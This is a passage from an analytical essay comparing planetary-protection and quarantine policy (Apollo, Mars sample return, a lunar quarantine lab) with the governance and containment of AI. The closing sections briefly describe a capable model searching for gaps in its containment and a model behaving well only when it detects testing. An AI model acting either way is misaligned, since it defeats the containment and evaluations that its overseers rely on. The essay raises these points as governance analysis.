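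A company that wants to settle Mars or mine an asteroid has much less reason to care about planetary protection. A crew could not meet the limits for Mars landers, since every human body carries trillions of microbes. COSPAR has set principles for crewed missions but no numerical limits.

Beresheet, a privately funded Israeli Moon lander, showed how easily a private payload can escape oversight. It left Florida on a SpaceX rocket in February 2019 and crashed on the Moon in April. In August Nova Spivack, founder of the Arch Mission Foundation, revealed that the digital archive his group had put aboard also contained tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years when dried. He had told neither his launch partners nor the space agencies. The United States and Israel both bore responsibility under Article VI, but neither took any significant action.

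The tardigrades probably did no harm, because they cannot feed or reproduce on the Moon. Today's rules would not require a lander at Beresheet's site to list them. It is more worrying that officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches and reviews their payloads, depended on the sender to tell them what the payload contained. They would have had the same problem with a payload going to Mars.

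Better disclosure would leave other gaps. Wiener and Hamilton write in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (2025) that NASA can impose planetary protection on a company only through a contract, and that the FAA concentrates on collisions and may lack the expertise to assess microbial risks. They add that some spacefaring countries lack well-developed rules. Officials have debated whether the Department of Commerce should supervise missions in space, but it would also have to acquire the expertise.

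### Presidential review in the United States

American agencies face one further check, which came out of nuclear testing. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation it left in orbit crippled several satellites. Astronomers were also protesting against a military plan to scatter millions of copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals. On 17 April 1963 President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 235 (NSAM-235), which required agencies to tell his science adviser in advance about any experiment that might have large-scale or lasting effects on the environment. People outside the sponsoring agency could then review the experiment, and the most serious cases went to the president.

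President Carter's directive PD/NSC-25 replaced it in December 1977. An agency must now send such proposals to the director of the White House science office, with an assessment of the likely effects. If people at home or abroad could reasonably be expected to allege major and lasting harm, the agency must submit the experiment even when it is confident that they would be wrong.

Under this rule, NASA's doubts about Moon germs would not have excused it from review. The reviewers also sit outside the agency, whereas NASA had a veto on the Apollo quarantine committee. But they work for the president, who may want the mission as much as the agency does. Kennedy, for example, set the deadline for landing on the Moon. The directive works through a sponsoring agency, so it gives the White House little control over a company that funds its own mission. Most of the launches reviewed under it carried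 nuclear power sources, and a 2019 presidential memorandum created a separate process for those. A mission bringing unsterilised rock from Mars would be a much better test of the original idea.

### Mars sample return

COSPAR classes any return from Mars as restricted Earth return, the class for material from a world that might harbour life. The craft must not break open on landing. Everything that touched Mars, including dust on the outside of a canister, must be either sterile or sealed in. Scientists must test the sample for life and hazards before distributing any unsterilised part of it, though COSPAR concedes that there may be no credible universal test for hazards until there is evidence of what Martian life is like. If the seal fails in space and nobody can sterilise the sample, the mission must abandon it. Apollo's planners put the crew's lives ahead of quarantine, a conflict that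 doesn't arise on a robotic mission.

The European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations, proposed the best-known standard for the seal in 2012. It recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres or more across be below 1 in a million. Earlier planning had used 0.2 micrometres, about the size of the smallest free-living bacteria. The Foundation's experts chose the lower figure because viruses and the tiny particles that carry genes between some bacteria are smaller than 0.2 micrometres. If engineers could not reach 0.01, the experts would consider allowing the release of particles of up to 0.05 micrometres, but nothing larger in any circumstances.

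The criterion avoids most of the guesswork in Norman Horowitz's old argument that back contamination was improbable. Roughly,

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{release}) \times P(\text{disaster given release})$$

Horowitz guessed at the chance that a release would cause disaster, which depends on whether Martian microbes exist and what they would do here. The Foundation instead limited the chance of a release. If that chance really is below 1 in a million, so is the chance of disaster, even if biologists are wrong about Mars.

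The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from Mars?* (2023) describes Genesis, a NASA capsule that brought back particles of the solar wind in 2004 and crashed in Utah because its designers had put its gravity switches the wrong way round. The design review, the verification process and a special final review all missed the mistake. No test programme can show that the chance of another such mistake is below 1 in a million. Engineers can remove some ways of failing, as NASA's plan for returning samples from Mars did by using a capsule that needed no parachute.

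A truck would have taken the samples from the landing site to a new laboratory built to biosafety level 4, the standard for the most dangerous germs. The laboratory also had to keep Earth's microbes off the rocks, the problem that had divided geologists and biologists in Houston. Some designs used what one NASA contractor, in National Geographic, called "containment inside of containment", with a high-pressure room inside a low-pressure zone and a double-walled layer of inert gas between them.

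NASA no longer has a mission to bring samples to such a laboratory. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency ended its joint programme with Europe in 2025 after the estimated cost reached $11 billion. The samples would not have arrived until 2040, according to *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026). The Perseverance rover is still collecting rocks. A new NASA team will start work in January 2027 and, by about the end of that year, recommend a way to fetch them. Europe, which was to supply the orbiter that carried the samples home, has no return mission of its own. Its next Mars rover, Rosalind Franklin, is due to launch in 2028 and will study its samples on Mars.

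The current case is China's Tianwen-3 mission, which is planned to launch in 2028 and return at least 500 grams of Martian samples in 2031. *China Moves Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission* (David, 2026) relays reports by the state news agency Xinhua that China will build a planetary protection laboratory in the city of Hefei to open, sterilise and test the samples. According to the same reports, an official there promised to follow COSPAR's policy. China's only reasons to keep that promise are its own interest and reputation.

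China has allowed more time to build its laboratory than NASA had before Apollo 11, but the schedule may still be tight. NASA staff, drawing on Apollo, warn in a white paper that such facilities can take years to develop. In *NASA renews Mars sample-return push as US media cites China pressure* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the space expert Pang Zhihao warns that rushing to be first could squeeze out essential testing. He was defending China's programme against talk of a race, but his warning fairly describes what happened to Apollo's quarantine.

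### The meteorite argument

Some critics think these precautions are unnecessary. Asteroid impacts have been knocking rocks off Mars for billions of years, and a few of them land on Earth. The *Bulletin* counted at least 175 known Martian meteorites in 2023. The critics argue that if Mars has microbes, they reached Earth long ago and did no obvious harm, so another half a kilogram of Martian rock will make no difference. Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, has made this argument for decades. David Paige, a scientist on the Perseverance mission, told the *Bulletin* that the history of natural exchange made him think the risks were "not very high".

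COSPAR accepts this reasoning for small bodies and icy worlds. A mission team answers six questions, including whether equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally, and a confident "yes" to any one of them is enough to lift containment. The test doesn't apply to Mars, which stays restricted.

The case for treating Mars differently is that returned samples would not be equivalent to the Martian meteorites that already reach Earth. Those meteorites are mostly hard volcanic rocks that survived a violent launch and then, typically, at least hundreds of thousands of years of radiation in space. Perseverance has been drilling into soft sediments in an ancient lake bed, which would probably not survive such a launch. A spacecraft would shield them and bring them to Earth within a few years. The National Research Council made this argument in 2009 and judged the danger low but not demonstrably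 zero.

As evidence for caution, the *Bulletin* cites a finding by Michael Daly and colleagues that drying and freezing made the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* far more resistant to radiation. They estimated that similar organisms could last hundreds of millions of years below the Martian surface, which makes living microbes in a sample more plausible. But the finding also supports the meteorite argument, because microbes that tough might survive inside a meteorite, in which case they have probably already reached Earth. That argument is strongest for hardy microbes in hard rock and offers little reassurance about delicate ones in mud or ice.

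Rocco Casagrande, a biosafety expert, has a separate reason for calm. He argues that infecting a human is "a highly evolved trait" that a Martian microbe would have had no chance to evolve. This is persuasive about disease, but it does less to rule out an organism that grows in soil or seawater and crowds out other life.

I find no sign that the people who most want the samples regard containment as an unreasonable price.

 

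Whetsel, Levine and colleagues want to use Martian samples to prepare for human missions. In their *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (2025), they strongly endorse containing any unsterilised material until scientists know more about what it might hold.

### A quarantine laboratory on the Moon

Other critics think the rules are too weak. In May 2026 Frederick Moxley, a biodefence consultant and former Pentagon adviser, and Anthony Ricciardi, a biologist at McGill University who studies invasive species, proposed in the journal *Ambio* that all extraterrestrial samples go first to a laboratory on the Moon. Robots would do all the handling, and nothing would leave for Earth until it was sterile. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* quotes them calling the likelihood of a disaster "largely unknowable", which they take as a reason for strict prevention.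 They argue that no laboratory on Earth can guarantee containment of an unknown organism. They also worry that a returning spacecraft might crash, according to McGill University's *NASA should build a biocontainment facility on the moon to protect Earth* (2026).

Their main evidence comes from invasive species, which have done irreversible damage after people moved them outside their native ranges. This evidence has the same weakness as Aaron Novick's example of the rabbit virus, because invasive species also evolved on Earth.

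Another of Ricciardi's arguments avoids this problem. In *Scientists call for a secure lunar quarantine facility for extraterrestrial samples* (David 2026), he describes "rebound contamination", in which a microbe from Earth travels to Mars, evolves there, and comes back changed. Strains of the bacterium *Enterobacter bugandensis* on the International Space Station have already become genetically distinct from those on the ground. Wiener and Hamilton raise a similar possibility, and doubt that Article IX clearly covers it. The mechanism is plausible, and such a microbe would already be adapted to life on Earth. But crews and equipment routinely return from the space station without any such quarantine, so if changed Earth microbes are the main worry, it is odd to start with a laboratory for Mars rocks.

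A laboratory on the Moon would help most with crashes and leaks, since a failure there would not release anything into a living environment. But it would be expensive, and scientists there could not use the large instruments that make it worth bringing samples back. Andy Spry, a planetary protection specialist, told Scientific American that an isolation facility on Earth was "a reasonable approach". COSPAR's policy is another obstacle because it treats the Earth and the Moon as a single environment, so that people can travel freely between them. A leak on the Moon would put that freedom in doubt, so a lunar laboratory would need containment about as good as one in Utah or Hefei. It could not be ready by 2031, and if Tianwen-3 keeps to its schedule, the first samples from Mars will come straight to Earth.

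## How the space precedents are applied to AI

Few writers have compared planetary protection with artificial intelligence, and most of them gave it only a sentence or two. Degroot, the historian who documented the breaches in the Apollo quarantine, made the link in a 2023 interview carried by the Deccan Herald, though he gave no example from AI. According to the reporter's paraphrase, he said that people working on climate change, nuclear weapons and AI also tend to play down existential risks, which could end humanity, and deal instead with smaller, more likely dangers.

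In *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity*, an essay for BBC Future, Fisher compares the opening of Apollo 11's hatch in the Pacific with the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Scientists had worried that the explosion's heat might start runaway fusion and burn off the atmosphere. Further studies suggested this was most likely impossible, and the test went ahead. Fisher cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that no disinterested expert had reviewed the calculations. Ord also notes that a 1954 nuclear test yielded 15 megatonnes when scientists had expected 6. Fisher lists misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, among the dangers that have emerged since.

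Fisher writes that NASA opened the hatch for the astronauts' comfort. This account is unfair because NASA's engineers feared for the crew's lives. It is much harder to condemn NASA for exposing everyone else to a very unlikely danger in order to protect three astronauts from a likely one.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that admired the government's efforts over Apollo received funding from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, but it addresses readers who worry about existential risk in general. Explicit comparisons with AI published in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Wiener and Hamilton mention AI only in passing while discussing how governments might regulate risks between planets. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, covers four technologies whose governance influential people already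 wanted to copy for AI: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Planetary protection is a minor precedent in that debate, and anyone who wants to use it has to work out most of the comparison themselves.

### Why people neglect rare catastrophes

*The tragedy of the uncommons*, by Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016), comes closest to offering a theory behind the comparison. It describes how people misjudge and mismanage a catastrophe because it is so rare. This differs from the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by overusing it. Wiener gives three causes of the uncommons tragedy, and Apollo's record supports some better than others.

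Unavailability is one reason people can underestimate a danger that has never occurred. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an event that has never happened. This fits Apollo well, because the engineers remembered Gus Grissom's capsule sinking but had no memory of a plague from space.

Another is numbing, where people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths. There is less sign of this in the Apollo record. The health officials who objected to the open hatch understood the stakes, but they had already signed away the power to insist.

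The last cause is underdeterrence. If the world ended, nobody could sue the people responsible, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to be careful. A company also has reason to discount the largest harms, because it cannot lose more than it owns. This cause is probably the most useful of the three for AI, because it is a reason to prefer rules that apply before an accident to penalties that follow one.

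According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, the best case for acting early is that people cannot learn from experience when the first mistake may be the last. Wiener does not think uncertainty alone justifies precaution, and he warns that a precaution can create a catastrophic risk of its own. In Duke Law's *Regulating risks in outer space* (2025), he calls for measures "not so stringent that they would stifle all space exploration".

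### Paying to guard against an unproven danger

Apollo shows that a government can spend substantial sums guarding against a danger that most of its own experts doubt. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price states the reasoning behind such spending as a rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote it because he thought well-qualified people were forgetting this rule in debates about AI.

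The Apollo quarantine was cheap, which limits its value as a precedent for AI. By one count the laboratory cost about $18 million, while the Apollo programme had cost about $24 billion by the end of 1969. The laboratory therefore added less than 0.1 per cent to the bill, and the quarantine did not delay the landing. A rule that slowed the development of AI would reduce companies' revenue and might cause a country to lose its lead over rivals. Congress's willingness to fund a building in Houston is little evidence that it would accept such a rule.

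A defender of the precedent can reply that many precautions with AI, such as outside testing and isolated computers, also cost little compared with the systems themselves. The precedent supports spending on those precautions, but it doesn't support delay. The rejection of the 30-pound filter for the capsule is evidence that even a small burden on the mission could be too much.

Price's rule also leaves open how much to spend, because that depends on the probability. NASA's own estimates for Apollo differed by a factor of ten, enough to change the answer. The rule is a good reason to look into a danger that seems unlikely, but it can't by itself justify any particular measure.

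### What a leaky quarantine is worth

Spending money on a barrier does not make the barrier work. Let $p$ be the chance that the hazard exists and $H$ the harm it would do if it escaped. Let $e_0$ be the chance of escape without a quarantine and $e_1$ the chance with one. The expected benefit of the quarantine is

$$B = p \times H \times (e_0 - e_1)$$

As an invented example, suppose a returning crew has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying an organism that, without a quarantine, would certainly escape and kill a billion people. Then $p \times H$ is 1,000 lives, the most that any quarantine could save on average.

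Suppose that the quarantine has two stages, the recovery at sea and the laboratory, and that both must hold. If $s$ is the chance of escape at sea and $l$ is the chance of escape from the laboratory, then

$$e_1 = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - l)$$

| Escape at sea | Escape from laboratory | Escape overall | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 50 |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 100 |
| 10% | 50% | 55% | 450 |
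| 10% | 0% | 10% | 900 |

Replacing a bad laboratory with a perfect one saves only 50 more lives if the hatch is left open, while fixing the hatch and keeping the bad laboratory saves 400 more.

A leaky quarantine can still save lives by delaying the organism's escape. Suppose the organism escapes 95 per cent of the time, but always after a three-week delay, and doctors use those weeks to prepare a treatment that prevents a fifth of the deaths. The delay then saves $0.95 \times 0.2 \times 1{,}000 = 190$ lives on average, nearly four times as many as the containment does. It saves nobody if the organism gets out on the first day, as it could have through the hatch, or if the doctors don't use the three weeks to prepare.

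The calculation so far assumes that the crew would have flown anyway. But the Public Health Service had threatened to keep them out of the country unless there was a proper quarantine. If there would have been no landing without the quarantine, $e_0$ is zero, and a quarantine that leaks 95 per cent of the time causes 950 deaths on average, because it makes the landing possible. The same problem arises when an AI company runs a dangerous test that it would not have run without a barrier it trusted.

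### Containment against the schedule

Jordan Bimm, a historian of science, told the New York Times that Apollo's quarantine was an example of "planetary protection security theatre". Degroot similarly wrote, in a paper quoted by Fast Company Middle East, that officials put likely risks to astronauts and machines ahead of unlikely risks to society. The lesson for AI would be that people with a deadline compromise containment and then keep quiet about it.

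Apollo was unusual, though, because a president had set the deadline and keeping the hatch shut might have killed the crew. An AI company can usually switch off a computer without endangering anyone, so perhaps its containment should hold better.

But AI companies have their own reasons to weaken containment, even when nobody's life is at stake. Competition can put as much pressure on them as Kennedy's deadline put on NASA. Containment can also make tests and models less useful, because designers learn more from a test of a model's hacking skills when the target is realistic, and a model can do more with internet access.

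A careless mistake in setting up such a test would be like the torn gloves in Houston. Leaving a model online because isolation is inconvenient would be more like the open hatch, which NASA had known about for almost three years.

In 1969, NASA kept its launch date even though the laboratory had failed its rehearsals. A company that stopped its work after a lapse would do better, but it would still choose what to tell the public. Degroot's count of exposed workers, drawn from archives, appeared 54 years after the event, and a company's own account of an accident may also be incomplete.

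### Scientists as their own regulators

COSPAR's rules are voluntary, and space agencies mostly follow them. That is some evidence that scientists can govern themselves, but people who argue about AI usually cite the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering instead. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on physical and biological barriers that would let the work resume. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the research it funded.

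The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, went back to Asilomar in January 2017 and produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object that the organisers invited the participants and left the public to accept the result. They also argue that the principles promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, and that they strengthen the industry's control over its own rules.

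Their best evidence comes from Berg himself, who wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". When many of the organisers of the 1975 meeting met again in 2000, those present agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

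Defenders of Asilomar point out that it improved laboratory safety and spared scientists heavier regulation. Berg credited its success to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. This is a fair defence of what happened in 1975, but it omits that scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose their grants. Similarly, a space agency that ignores COSPAR may ruin its own search for life. An AI company has a reputation to protect, but much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

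Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they call fears of future catastrophe a diversion from known harms such as surveillance and discrimination. That objection is about what the rules should cover, and it would apply equally if a parliament wrote them.

In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, proposes another kind of voluntary arrangement, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). He compares dangerous superintelligent AI with an invasion by hostile aliens. He says both are "hypothetical, unprovable, and potentially catastrophic", yet the possibility of an invasion does not paralyse space policy. He wants an institute to agree on the signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means superintelligent AI, as well as tests for it and what researchers should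 do if they find it. Companies would report results voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report companies that hid them.

*How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* reports that the International Academy of Astronautics has ratified revised SETI protocols, under which astronomers verify a signal and disclose it soon afterwards. An astronomer who detects an alien signal has no product to protect, and the senders are probably many years' travel away. But a company that detects AGI will have it running on its own computers, with rivals close behind and a strong reason to keep the news to itself.

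Castro's case for waiting is also open to doubt. He wrote that monitoring and managing AGI was premature before anyone knew whether it was possible, and that existing models were not the ones people feared. But a model could be dangerous enough to need containment even if it wasn't AGI. His proposals to agree on tests beforehand and to give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns would still be useful.

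### A veto from outside

The Apollo quarantine happened more because the Public Health Service had the power to turn the crew away than because scientists showed restraint. The closest equivalent for AI would be a law requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

Such a law would improve on the health service's position by letting a regulator refuse a product before release, while the company still has time to fix the problem. The health service could have used its power only at the border, with the crew already on their way home and the world watching. But it bargained that power away, and an AI regulator could do the same if it gave the companies, or officials who want their products quickly, a say in each refusal.

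Approval before release would also come too late to prevent some accidents, because a model could escape while its developer was still training or testing it. For Apollo, the health service had to certify the laboratory as well as admit the crew. An equivalent system for AI would need to cover the places where companies train and test their models.

### Where microbes and AI differ

NASA could not change whether the Moon had microbes, but AI developers build their models, so they can try to reduce $p$, the chance that a model is dangerous, as well as the chance that it escapes. However, a Moon rock is still useful inside a sealed cabinet, whereas a model earns its developer money only when customers can use it.

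Containing software is also a different problem from containing microbes. A microbe might escape by chance through a torn glove, but a capable model may search for a gap in its containment in order to finish a task. Anyone who obtains a model's files can also copy them. Vermeer finds that effective governance of technology has mostly relied on controlling physical things, because information is far harder to control. For AI, the obvious things to control are the specialised chips used to train and run models, and the United States already restricts their export.

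Developers can test AI in stages, starting with small models or a few trusted users, and learn from minor failures. This weakens Wiener's best argument for precaution, which applies where nobody can learn from a mistake, but only as long as the early failures resemble the later ones. A model that behaves well when it detects that it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere, and a more capable model may fail in ways its predecessors could not.

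Competition makes the precedent harder to apply. Only the United States was bringing people back from the Moon, so one agency's precautions covered almost the whole risk. Suppose instead that ten companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a disastrous escape, independently of one another. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or nearly 10 per cent. A single company that eliminated its own risk entirely would lower this by less than one percentage point, and might lose customers to the other nine.

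The Moon stayed the same between missions, so harmless samples from three landings gave NASA good reason to expect that the next ones would be harmless too. A safe record for one AI model is weaker evidence about its successor, because developers build the successor to do things the old model could not. They would have to assess the safety of each new model and pay to contain it until they had an answer.
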